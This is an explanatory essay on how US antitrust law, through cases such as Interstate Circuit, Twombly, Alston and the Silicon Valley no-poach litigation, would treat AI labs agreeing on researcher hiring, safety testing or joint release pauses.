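# Whether antitrust law stops AI labs from coordinating on researcher hiring and safety

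## What antitrust law forbids and how courts decide

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States it rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and it applies to every industry unless Congress has granted an antitrust exemption, a statute that removes some or all liability for specified conduct. Insurers and farm cooperatives have exemptions, but AI developers do not. Section 1 therefore covers the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs sell competing products and recruit from the same small pool of researchers.

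Suppose two AI labs draft four separate agreements: not to hire each other's researchers (a no-poach agreement), to share reports of attacks on their systems, to run the same safety test on every new model, and to hold back their next models for six months while they study a danger both have noticed. A careful lawyer would probably approve the sharing of attack reports, ask for the exact wording of the testing agreement, and advise against signing the no-poach agreement or the six-month delay. The same sincere concern may lie behind all four drafts, but that would help the labs less than most people expect.

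To win under Section 1, a plaintiff must prove that an agreement exists, that it restrains trade unreasonably, and that it affects commerce between states (Sicalides, Weiss and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*). Labs that sell nationwide could hardly dispute the effect on commerce, so the fights are over whether there was an agreement and whether it was unreasonable.

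### What counts as an agreement

A lab that acts alone does not break Section 1. It may stop hiring from a rival, copy the rival's safety test or shelve a model for a year, so long as the decision is its own. (Section 2 of the act, on monopoly, does apply to single companies, but it has little bearing on cooperation.)

The easiest agreement to establish is an express one, such as a memorandum signed by two chief executives to delay releasing their next models until spring. A promise over the phone counts equally.

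Courts also infer tacit agreements from what companies do. Suppose the research chiefs of two labs have dinner, and the following week both labs withdraw their outstanding offers to each other's staff, although each is short of people and had been raising its bids. A jury could find an agreement even though nobody wrote anything down, because the sudden change makes little sense for either lab unless it knew the other would do the same.

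That kind of reasoning goes back to the Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). Interstate ran first-run movie theaters in Texas and was losing customers to cheaper theaters that showed films later, often two for one ticket. In July 1934 its manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight. To have their films shown in Interstate's theaters, the distributors would have to make the cheaper theaters charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and stop showing the films in double features. Each distributor met separately with Interstate, and each agreed to the demands for the same four cities. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demands among themselves, according to *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of course notes from Applied Antitrust.

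The Court still found a single conspiracy, by five votes to three. Each distributor knew that the other seven had the letter. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have lost business and goodwill, but all of them stood to gain if they all imposed the terms. The distributors had also kept the executives who would have known the truth off the witness stand, and the majority held that against them. Under the broad rule from this case, rivals conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, knowing that the plan calls for joint action.

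Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Interstate was the hub, the distributors were the spokes, and the understanding among the distributors was the rim. This matters for AI because many safety proposals put a neutral body in the middle. Suppose an outside evaluator writes to five labs, names all five, and asks each to hold back any model that scores above a set line on a bioweapons test. Each lab signs its own contract with the evaluator, knowing that the others are signing too. A court could find one agreement among the five even if no lab had spoken to another. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, considers a similar scheme and judges separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct pact. But the contracts would still work like a joint restraint, since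 one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

Language in *Interstate Circuit* and a 1946 tobacco case suggested that similar behavior might sometimes prove a conspiracy by itself. The Supreme Court pulled back from that in 1954, as Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) recounts. The leading modern decision on the question is the Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers had sued the regional phone companies created by the breakup of AT&T. The companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said that entering a neighbor's territory might make quick money "but that doesn't make it right."

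The customers lost at the start of the case because a complaint must include facts that point to an actual agreement, and theirs did not. Companies in a concentrated market watch one another and often make the same move, each for its own reasons. The Court repeated that this behavior, known as conscious parallelism, is lawful even when the imitation is deliberate. Here, each phone company had its own obvious reason to resist newcomers.

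Labs often engage in parallel conduct. For example, one lab may delay a model, and its rival, no longer under pressure, may take an extra month for testing. This is parallel conduct even if the first lab hoped for that response. A plaintiff has a stronger case that the labs agreed to delay if it can also show that they met privately shortly beforehand, or that a delay would have been against a lab's own interest unless the others joined in.

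Defendants have a strong interest in early dismissal because it spares them discovery, the stage when the plaintiff can demand internal documents. The Court in *Twombly* worried that the expense of discovery pushes companies to settle even weak claims. A lab would also have reason to fear disclosure, since a plaintiff would ask for its employees' messages about rivals' hiring and release plans.

If a lab's chief executive emails a competitor proposing that both labs delay their next models, and gets no reply, there is no agreement and so no violation of Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The FTC treats an invitation to collude as one of those methods, even if nobody accepts it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Solicitations to Collude Are the Worst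 Type of Invitation*, the FTC has extended this to public remarks. In 2006 it brought a complaint against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks on a call with financial analysts. Mondaq's *FTC Settles Complaint Alleging Company Attempted to Use Analyst Call to Collude* notes that the FTC did not allege that Valassis's rival had accepted. In 2010 the FTC charged the truck-rental company U-Haul, which had used an analyst call to urge its closest competitor to raise prices, as Cooley's *Analyst Calls* describes.

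Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory in either case. The International Center for Law & Economics is skeptical of broad readings of Section 5, but it reports agreement that the section covers invitations to collude. The question now has practical importance because of the labs' public statements in 2026 about slowing down.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Courts have long read Section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade, because every contract restrains someone and a literal reading would outlaw much ordinary commerce. The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) describes two ways a restraint can be unreasonable.

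Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that judges condemn them by type without examining their effects or the reasons behind them. Nearly all are agreements between direct competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output by limiting what, how much or when they produce. The per se rule usually applies to naked restraints, which limit competition between rivals without serving a wider joint project. A bare no-poach agreement between two labs fits that description. The six-month delay also fits it, at least in form, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a formal pact to pause as a naked output restriction.

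It is less certain whether a court would hold a safety pause illegal per se. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should apply the per se rule only to kinds of restraint they have considerable experience with and can confidently expect to strike down nearly every time. The labs would argue that no judge has experience with a safety pause. Their opponents would answer that judges have more than a century of experience with competitors who agree to hold back products, and that the stated reason for the agreement makes no difference. The opponents have the easier argument, but they might not win.

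Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. They usually do this in three steps, with the burden of proof shifting between the parties. Suppose, for example, that several labs adopt the common safety test, big customers start to insist on it, and a small developer that cannot afford to run it sues.

1. The developer must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition. It can do so directly, with evidence of higher prices, reduced output or lower quality. Or it can show that the labs have market power and add some evidence that the test hurts competition.
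2. If the developer succeeds, the labs must show a benefit to competition. They might say that one trusted test lets hospitals and banks compare models, and brings in buyers who had stayed away.
3. If the labs succeed too, the developer can still win by proving that substantially less restrictive means would bring the same benefit. Perhaps the labs could have published the test and let each company decide whether to use it.

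Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. *Alston* cites a brief in which a group of professors counted 897 rule-of-reason cases decided since 1977 and found that courts had decided 809 of them, or 90%, on the ground that the plaintiff had not shown substantial harm. In *American Express*, governments challenged contract terms that stopped merchants from steering customers to cheaper cards. They showed that merchants' fees had gone up, but they lost because the majority required proof of harm across the whole market, including cardholders.

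That 90% is only limited comfort for the labs. The terms in *American Express* were vertical, between a company and its own customers, and the majority said in a footnote that agreements between competitors are different. A court may not need to define the market precisely before it finds that an agreement between competitors causes harm. Courts can also use a "quick look," a shortened review for restraints whose effect is plain to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

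In *Alston*, the plaintiffs got through all three steps. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, limited what colleges could offer their athletes. The athletes proved that the limits held down their compensation, which the NCAA barely disputed. It argued instead that fans value amateur sport. The trial judge accepted this in part, because paying athletes salaries like those of professionals might put fans off. Education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid tutoring, would not be mistaken for such salaries, so the judge struck down the limits on those benefits and left the rest standing. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed.

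*Alston* matters for safety cooperation because the Court refused to weigh other values against competition. The NCAA argued that it served higher education, a goal more important than commerce. The justices cited two earlier cases in which similar defenses had failed. In one, engineers said that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In the other, criminal defense lawyers who refused court appointments until their pay rose pleaded social justice. An industry that wants other values to outweigh competition has to ask Congress.

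So the labs could not defend their agreement at step two just by saying that it makes the world safer. They would have to show that the added safety helps competition, for example by improving the product or making buyers more willing. That isn't hard for some agreements. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists better security and less duplicated work among the gains from cooperation between AI companies, and shared threat reports plausibly deliver both. An agreement to delay is much harder to defend this way, because customers get less and get it later. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different in kind because its worst risks fall largely on people outside any transaction. But for the same reason, the benefit of reducing those risks fits badly into a test built around buyers and sellers.

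### Restraints that serve a joint project

Many useful projects need some limit on competition to work. William Howard Taft, then a federal appeals judge, explained how to tell these limits from cartels in the 1898 *Addyston Pipe* case. For example, a man who sells his shop may promise the buyer not to open another across the street. The promise restrains trade, but without it few people would pay a fair price for the shop.

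Courts call such a limit an ancillary restraint. The party defending it must point to a legitimate joint project that exists apart from the restraint, and the restraint must be reasonably necessary to that project. If it meets both conditions, courts judge it under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se, though they can still find it unlawful.

Suppose two labs set up a joint team to test their models for dangerous behavior. Each lends ten researchers for half a year and promises not to hire the other's ten while the project runs. That promise is probably ancillary, because a lab would hesitate to lend its best people if the partner could hire them away. A promise that covered every employee of both companies, with no end date, would be broader than the project needs.

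The "reasonably necessary" standard leaves some leeway. *Alston* rejects the idea that companies must find the least restrictive means, since a clever lawyer can always think of a milder one afterward. Whether the hiring promise lasts six months or seven should not matter to a judge. But the leeway covers only what the project needs. In a comparison the opinion borrows from an appeals court, McDonald's restaurants may coordinate the launch of a new hamburger, but that does not mean they may agree on wages for counter workers.

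A project's name does not determine whether it is legal either. American Airlines and JetBlue called their Northeast alliance a joint venture. Under it, they ran most of their flights in and out of New York and Boston as if they were one airline. A federal appeals court ruled against the alliance in 2024. According to Sicalides and colleagues, the judges considered its terms and effects rather than its label, and found that it reduced service and had no benefit that the airlines couldn't have achieved by other means. Labs that founded a "safety consortium" could expect judges to examine its terms and effects in the same way.

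### Rivals for staff

Companies in different industries can still compete for employees. A frontier lab and a hedge fund share few customers, but both may want to hire the same machine-learning engineer. If they agree not to recruit from each other, the harm is that the engineer has one fewer employer bidding for their work. Antitrust law protects people who sell their work as well as people who buy products. It also protects suppliers. In 1948 the Supreme Court let beet growers sue sugar refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for beets.

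Economists call buyers' market power monopsony. In *Alston*, the NCAA did not dispute that it had this power over college athletes, who had nowhere else to sell their labor. It also did not argue that the athletes had to prove harm to fans as well. When the Justice Department sued six technology companies over hiring pacts in 2010, it relied on their competition for staff, although their products ranged from Intel's chips to Pixar's films.

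*Alston* left open whether an employer may justify harm to workers by pointing to benefits for customers. Some outside groups argued that a court should not trade competition in one market against competition in another. The athletes did not press the point, so the Court assumed, without deciding, that such a defense was available. A lab that defended a hiring restraint as good for its product's security would be relying on that assumption.

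### Who can sue, and what it costs

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and is the only federal agency that can bring criminal charges under it. In practice it prosecutes naked restraints. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For most other agreements, the department files a civil suit and asks a judge to stop the conduct.

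The FTC has no criminal powers, and its normal remedy is an order. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which covers everything Section 1 forbids and some conduct beyond it, such as an invitation to collude that goes unanswered. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5. A lab that made such an invitation would therefore deal mainly with the FTC, and would probably face years of supervision rather than a large payment.

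State attorneys general can also sue under the Sherman Act and seek damages for their residents. They often work alongside the federal agencies. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) summarizes a recent case in which the FTC alleged that Zillow had paid Redfin $100 million in 2025 to leave the business of listing rental apartments online and stay out for up to nine years. The FTC invoked both Section 1 and Section 5, and five states filed their own complaint.

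The largest sums usually come from private suits. A winning plaintiff recovers treble damages, three times the proven loss, plus attorney's fees, and one class action can combine thousands of small claims. Suppose two labs agree not to hire from each other, and 2,000 researchers each lose $50,000 in pay. Their total loss is $100 million, which is trebled to $300 million. Each lab is liable for the whole amount, and a lab that pays can't recover a share from the other. If one settles early for $40 million, the other still faces $260 million, so both have a strong reason to settle first.

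California has its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, which forbids combinations that restrain trade and provides for treble damages. It would come up in almost any dispute about researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. California judges look to federal decisions for guidance but are not bound by them. In some respects, the Act favors plaintiffs more than federal law does. People who bought through a middleman can recover damages, which federal law mostly denies them. And under an amendment in effect since January 2026, plaintiffs don't have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. They must still allege a plausible agreement, but the labs could not count on *Twombly* to get a Cartwright Act claim dismissed as early as a federal one.

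### Why federal forbearance does not end the risk

If the Justice Department and the FTC approve of a safety agreement and tell the labs they won't challenge it, a criminal case becomes very unlikely, and a judge may give some weight to the agencies' view. But Felstead points out that this assurance does not bind state attorneys general. It does not bind a class of researchers or customers either, and any of these parties could still sue immediately.

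States can continue an antitrust case without the federal government. The federal government and a group of states brought the *American Express* case together in 2010. After they lost on appeal, Ohio and ten other states took the case to the Supreme Court on their own (SCOTUSblog, *Divided court defines credit-card networks as single two-sided market*). They lost there too, but by then American Express had spent nearly eight years in litigation.

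One agency's approval does not bind another. The Transportation Department let the American–JetBlue alliance go ahead in January 2021, after the airlines made concessions, but the Justice Department, six states and the District of Columbia sued that September.

Agencies also change their policies, so an agreement that labs sign under a friendly administration could end up in court under the next one. For more than two decades, companies planning joint projects could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included safe harbors for defined kinds of conduct that the agencies said they would not ordinarily challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, with the FTC split three to two. By June 2026, Felstead reports, they had opened a public inquiry into the same subject. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, and longer if the companies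 hid what they did.

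## Agreements not to hire each other's researchers

From at least 2005 until 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had a series of no-poach agreements, under which they would not recruit one another's employees. They made these agreements because skilled people were hard to replace and bidding wars over them were expensive, reasons that would be familiar to an AI lab. The lawsuits that followed made the executives' emails public, so we know in unusual detail how the agreements worked.

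### How the Silicon Valley pacts worked

The practice began in film animation. In 1986 George Lucas sold Lucasfilm's computer graphics division to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar, and the two companies agreed not to compete for each other's staff. According to Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025), which summarizes a paper by Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, neither company would cold-call the other's employees, meaning approach people who had not applied for a job. If someone did apply, the company would tell the other before making an offer, and the two would not bid against each other. So an employee who applied to the other company could not use its offer to get a raise from their current employer.

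Jobs also ran Apple, and he extended the idea to its rivals. Employees later brought a class action, *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, in which Judge Lucy Koh (2014) counted six agreements between pairs of companies: Pixar–Lucasfilm, Apple–Adobe, Apple–Google, Apple–Pixar, Google–Intuit and Google–Intel.

Apple and Adobe reached their agreement in a few emails in May 2005. Steve Jobs complained to Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, that Adobe was recruiting Apple employees. Chizen thought they had already agreed not to recruit each other's senior employees, and proposed to keep the agreement limited to them. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen gave in at once, and the next day Adobe's head of human resources told recruiters that all Apple employees were off limits.

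Jobs also pressured Google when it tried to recruit from the team behind Apple's web browser. He told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war," and Google stopped. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google fired the recruiter within the hour. Jobs forwarded the news to a colleague with a smiley face. Google also dropped a plan for an engineering center in Paris because Jobs did not want it to hire four engineers, three of whom had already left Apple.

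The executives knew this was risky. Schmidt wanted to share Google's "do not call" list with competitors only orally, so as not to "create a paper trail over which we can be sued later." Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, described "a handshake 'no recruit'" with Schmidt and asked a colleague to keep it quiet. The lack of a signed document protected nobody, as the law of agreements would predict. The Justice Department challenged the Google–Intuit pact along with the rest, even though only Google had promised not to call the other company's employees.

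Palm, a phone maker, was among the companies that refused. Jobs proposed a pact to its chief executive, Edward Colligan, and threatened to sue Palm over patents if it declined. Colligan wrote back that the proposal "is not only wrong, it is likely illegal," and that Palm could not turn people away just because they worked for Apple. Jobs advised him to look at Apple's patent portfolio before making a final decision. Palm still did not join, so there was no violation of Section 1, though today the FTC might treat the proposal as an invitation to collude. Colligan's email is a good model for the chief executive of an AI lab who gets a similar proposal, because it put his refusal in writing.

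Facebook also refused a pact. Google's recruiting director suggested a mutual "do not call" agreement in March 2008, after finding that Facebook was cold-calling Google's engineers, but Facebook turned it down and kept hiring. In 2010 Google raised the base salary of all its salaried employees by 10% and gave everyone $1,000 in cash, which suggests how much the pacts were worth to employers.

The pacts relied on a small circle of people. Otellini sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell, who chaired Intuit's board, was co-lead director of Apple and advised Google, carried messages between Jobs and Schmidt. *Labor Market Collusion through Common Leadership* (Prager 2023) studied links between executives and directors across more than fifty technology companies and found that pairs of companies were disproportionately likely to enter a no-poach pact after they began to share a senior leader. Companies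 need some such channel to sustain an illegal pact because no court will enforce it. An investor with seats on the boards of two AI labs would be well placed to carry messages between them, and a plaintiff's lawyer would request that investor's emails early in a lawsuit.

### The consent decree and the class action

A whistleblower prompted the Justice Department to investigate in 2009. In September 2010 it sued six of the companies and settled the same day. It settled with Lucasfilm later that year and with eBay in 2014. The settlement with the six was a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate. The complaint covered only cold-calling, but the decree barred the six for five years from any agreement that kept anyone from recruiting or otherwise competing for employees. The companies paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Google said there was "no evidence that our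 policy hindered hiring or affected wages," according to eWeek.

Some of these companies worked together on products, so they could argue that the pacts were ancillary to a joint project. The department answered that none of the pacts was limited by place, job, product group or time, so they were broader than any collaboration could reasonably need.

Employees then sued for damages. They had to explain how a ban on cold calls could hurt people whom no recruiter would have called. They argued that pay at these companies moved together. Each company had salary bands and tried to keep pay fair within teams, so a raise for one engineer with an outside offer put upward pressure on colleagues' pay. The companies' own documents supported this. One Google employee wrote that people who got counteroffers told colleagues and competitors about them. eBay's chief executive had complained to Schmidt that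 Google was driving up salaries across the valley, and a year later Google put eBay on its list.

In April 2013, Koh refused to let the employees sue as a class. While they were trying again, Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for $20 million. Koh certified a class of technical employees that October, and the following spring she rejected the remaining companies' attempts to end the case before trial. A month before the trial date, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $324.5 million.

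Michael Devine, one of the employees who represented the class, objected that this was too little, and in August 2014 Koh agreed. She compared it with the earlier settlement, in which three companies that had paid 5% of the class's total compensation settled for $20 million. At the same rate, the four companies that had paid the other 95% would owe at least $380 million, and the employees' case had become much stronger since then.

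The four companies raised their offer to $415 million, which Koh (2015) approved in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*. The 64,466 class members received an average of about $5,770. The employees' expert had estimated their losses at about $3.07 billion, and all the settlements together recovered about 14% of that. If a jury had accepted the expert's estimate, treble damages would have been more than $9 billion. Animation and visual effects workers brought more lawsuits, which Conversable Economist reports settled for $168 million.

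The best-known no-poach case in American law ended without a ruling on whether the pacts were illegal. The employees had asked Koh to treat them as per se illegal, but that motion was still pending when the companies' settlement ended the case.

### What the pacts did to pay

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2024), by the economist Matthew Gibson, provides the best evidence on pay. It estimates that the pacts cut salaries at the participating companies by 5.6% on average. Gibson used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the pay gap between participating and other technology companies while the pacts were in force with the gap after the investigation ended them. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as the 2008 recession.

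The salaries come from Glassdoor, a website where employees report their pay. An earlier version of the study, Gibson (2021), compares full-time employees in similar jobs from 2007 to 2018 at eight participating companies (the seven in the class action plus eBay) and at other companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. Salaries at the participating companies were about 5% lower while the pacts lasted, began to catch up after 2009, and had caught up by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower, though Glassdoor has much less data on those.

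The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* converts the later estimate into about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. An expert hired by the employees reached a similar total using different data.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Posner and Zheng count more than forty companies in the wider web of pacts, including Microsoft, which Gibson uses for comparison. If the pacts also held down Microsoft's pay, the true effect was larger than 5.6%. But Google's 10% raise in 2010 was a response to Facebook, which had never joined a pact, so some of Google's catching up might have happened even if the pacts had survived. For AI researchers, who may receive most of their pay in stock, the salary estimate is probably a conservative starting point.

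### Seven criminal cases

The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone over the Silicon Valley pacts. In October 2016 it announced that from then on it would treat naked no-poach agreements as crimes, along with wage-fixing agreements, in which employers agree on what to pay. Axinn's *A Labor of Love* counts seven cases that followed, starting in December 2020. Most concerned health care workers.

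| Case | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal (Texas) | Fixing physical therapists' pay | Jury acquitted both defendants of the antitrust charge in 2022, convicted Jindal of obstruction |
| Surgical Care Affiliates (Texas) | Not soliciting rivals' senior staff | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2023 |
| VDA and Hee (Nevada) | Fixing school nurses' pay and not hiring each other's nurses | VDA pleaded guilty in 2022; Hee entered pretrial diversion |
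| DaVita and Thiry (Colorado) | Not soliciting rivals' staff | Jury acquitted both in 2022 |
| Patel (Connecticut) | Not hiring rivals' aerospace engineers | Judge acquitted all six defendants in 2023 |
| Manahe (Maine) | Fixing home care workers' pay and not hiring each other's workers | Jury acquitted all four defendants in 2023 |
| Lopez (Nevada) | Fixing home health nurses' pay | Jury convicted in 2025 |

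Judges have generally allowed the charges to go ahead, as Fisher Phillips notes, while juries have been reluctant to convict. The two did not necessarily disagree, because a judge can let a charge go ahead without deciding whether the defendant is guilty.

Before trial, a judge assumes the indictment's allegations are true and decides whether they describe a crime. The defendants argued that courts had too little experience with labor agreements to condemn them without studying their effects. In *Jindal*, the judge answered that a wage is a price, and that courts have long treated price fixing between buyers as illegal per se. In *DaVita*, the judge reasoned similarly that employers who divide up workers are doing much the same thing as sellers who promise not to approach each other's customers, which is a classic form of illegal market division.

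The *DaVita* judge added, however, that not every no-hire agreement divides a market, so prosecutors would have to prove that this one did and that the defendants meant it to. DaVita runs kidney dialysis clinics, and its chief executive, Kent Thiry, had reached understandings with companies run by former colleagues. Under one, a DaVita employee who wanted to apply to the other company had to tell their boss first. The judge instructed the jurors that they could convict only if the defendants had intended to end meaningful competition for the employees. The defense pointed to people who had changed companies anyway, and the jury acquitted.

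*Patel* failed for much the same reason. Prosecutors accused a manager at the jet engine maker Pratt & Whitney and five executives at its engineering suppliers of restricting hiring among the suppliers. After hearing the government's evidence, the judge ended the case without a jury verdict, finding so many exceptions and so much actual hiring that no reasonable jury could say the companies had divided the market. In *Manahe*, managers of home care agencies in Maine had discussed pay and hiring and drafted an agreement, but they argued that they had never settled on one.

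The government's first conviction in this area was of VDA, a staffing company that admitted it had agreed with a competitor to fix nurses' wages and not to hire each other's nurses at a Nevada school district (Hinckley Allen, 2022). VDA paid only a $62,000 fine and $72,000 in restitution.

The conviction of Eduardo Lopez was a much bigger success for the Justice Department. Lopez ran a home health care company in Las Vegas and, from 2016 to 2019, conspired with competitors to cap the pay of hundreds of nurses. He then sold the business for more than $10 million without telling the buyer about the criminal investigation, according to the department's *Jury Convicts Home Health Agency Executive*. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $550,000. The department's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud* also lists $2.5 million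 in restitution to the buyer and the forfeiture of $10.5 million from the sale.

It is hard to know how much the fraud counts influenced the jury on the antitrust count. A defendant who hid an investigation from a buyer is easier to dislike than one who only capped wages. Lopez's antitrust conviction was for fixing pay, and when he was sentenced, no jury had yet convicted anyone for a no-poach agreement alone. Even so, Mondaq's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter 2026 Edition* predicts that the department, having won the Lopez case, will keep investigating both kinds of agreement.

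The acquittals offer executives at AI labs only limited reassurance. The criminal cases were weak because the understandings were loose and had many exceptions. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a strict pact with enforcement emails like those between Jobs and Schmidt. Jurors might have little sympathy for AI researchers, who earn far more than nurses, and lawyers for the Silicon Valley employees had the same worry about their clients. But researchers suing as a class would only have to persuade a jury that a pact was more likely than not, and they could also argue that it was unlawful under the rule of reason.

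### When a no-hire promise is lawful

Two appeals court decisions show how judges decide whether a promise not to hire counts as an ancillary restraint.

In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), both companies supplied traveling nurses to hospitals. AMN had more requests than it could fill and passed some to Aya as a subcontractor. In return, Aya promised not to solicit AMN's employees. In 2015, Aya began recruiting them, and AMN ended the relationship. Aya then sued, arguing that the promise was illegal per se.

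The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for AMN. The two rivals' collaboration got hospitals more nurses, and AMN would have been less willing to share its business with a competitor that could use the contact to take its staff. Aya argued that the promise was broader than necessary, but the judges did not require the narrowest possible restraint. They applied the rule of reason, and Aya lost at the first step because it had not shown substantial harm to competition in any market. Federal trial judges in San Francisco must follow this decision, so it is the labs' most useful precedent.

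The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023) is less favorable to employers. McDonald's franchise contracts used to forbid franchisees from hiring anyone who worked at another McDonald's or had left one within the past six months. Leinani Deslandes, who worked at a franchise in Florida, said the rule had kept her from a better-paid job at a company-run restaurant. The trial judge dismissed the per se claim because the clause was part of a franchise system that increased output.

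The appeals court revived the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a clause does not become ancillary just by appearing in a contract that does some good. McDonald's had to show what this clause contributed. It may have encouraged restaurants to train workers by stopping nearby restaurants from hiring them away. But the court questioned why a clause with that purpose would cover the whole country, when few restaurant workers would move across it for a similar job, and why it would last as long as a worker stayed rather than for the time it took to recover the cost of training. The court could not answer these questions from the complaint alone.

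Easterbrook also rejected the idea that a benefit to customers could excuse lower pay for workers, reasoning that antitrust law protects competition for labor in its own right. The Supreme Court had left that question open in *Alston*.

*Aya* and *Deslandes* are compatible because the Ninth Circuit had a full factual record and the Seventh Circuit had only a complaint. The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to avoid discovery. A lab with a sensible no-hire clause may well win in the end, but only after the plaintiffs have read its recruiters' messages in discovery.

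### Four examples from AI

Suppose that two labs each employ 150 people in alignment and security, and their chief executives agree that neither will recruit from the other's teams. The promise is not ancillary to any joint project, so a court would very probably call it illegal per se. It would not help that the pact covers only a small part of each company, because a safety researcher has few possible employers and the pact removes one of the best. A pact that banned only cold calls and let people apply on their own might be harder to prosecute as a crime, but the Justice Department sued over pacts of that kind in 2010.

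Suppose the two labs spend four months testing each other's models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each assigns 20 people, who will learn much about their counterparts' skills. The contract bars each lab from soliciting the other's 20 until two months after the tests end, but lets it hire anyone who answers a public advertisement. *Aya* supports this clause, and the labs could explain its limits, because it covers only the people on the project and only the period when the contact gives each lab an unusual advantage in recruiting them. It would be much harder to defend if it renewed each year after the testing stopped. California's ban on noncompetes can also invalidate a clause that federal antitrust law would allow.

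The third example is a kind of deal in which large companies take over an AI start-up's team without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. About $30 million of that was reportedly for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and with the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. The full contracts are mostly not public, so it is hard to know whether they restrict later hiring.

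Such a deal could easily include a promise not to hire. Suppose a lab licenses a start-up's technology, hires 30 of its 80 employees, and promises not to hire the other 50 for a year. The start-up can argue that without this promise, the lab could take the rest of its staff after paying only for a license. The lab might in turn ask the start-up not to recruit the 30 back for a year, since it paid largely to get them. Both terms resemble the shop owner's promise not to open across the street from the buyer, and a court would probably judge them under the rule of reason. A court would be more suspicious if the start-up had to promise not to hire anyone from the lab for five years, or to stop the lab's competitors from recruiting the remaining 50. Those terms would protect the lab from competition that has little to do with the deal. The remaining 50 employees would have good reason to sue over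 the lab's promise not to hire them, because they lose a wealthy potential employer and may get nothing in exchange.

Section 1 allows a lab to decide by itself not to recruit from a rival, even if the rival's staff earn less as a result. The lab might buy computing power from that company and not want to annoy it, or its chief executive might think that raids on other labs' safety teams are bad for everyone. But if the lab tells the rival about its policy and the rival promises to do the same, they have an agreement. A jury could also find an agreement if the rival complains about a recruiter and the lab apologizes and promises that it will not happen again, as Google did with Apple. A lab with such a policy should write down its own reasons for it and not discuss it with the other company.

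### Whether a safety reason would help

Under the per se rule, a lab cannot defend a no-poach pact by arguing that it keeps safety teams stable. The argument could well be true, since people who understand a model's safeguards are hard to replace, and losing half of them a month before a launch may make the launch more dangerous.

The need for a stable team could help justify a no-hire agreement as an ancillary restraint. In the cyberattack tests, the labs can argue that the project would fail if one side hired the other's testers halfway through. But that argument applies only to the joint project. To keep its other staff, each lab can offer higher pay, better work or a bonus for staying until after the launch, all without talking to the other lab. Under the rule of reason, these would count as less restrictive alternatives, and Google's reply to Facebook would be enough for a plaintiff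 to show that they work.

Another problem is that stable teams might benefit customers and the public at the expense of researchers' pay. Under Easterbrook's reasoning in *Deslandes*, the labs could not use those benefits to justify lower pay, though the assumption in *Alston* might at least let them make the argument. Stability also resembles what the Silicon Valley executives wanted. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, testified that recruiting "messes up the pay structure."

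The argument that a pact slows the race is worse for the labs in court, though it might be a better reason from society's point of view if the race is as dangerous as many researchers believe. The labs would in effect be saying that they agreed to weaken competition because it was producing bad results. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defense from the engineers who said that competitive bidding endangered the public. The argument would also give prosecutors the proof they lacked in *DaVita*, that the defendants intended to end meaningful competition.

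The pact probably wouldn't slow research much, either, because researchers who cannot move between the two labs can still do the same work where they are or join a third lab. A safety motive might make a jury more sympathetic in a criminal trial, or persuade prosecutors to pursue other cases instead, but a lab could not count on either.

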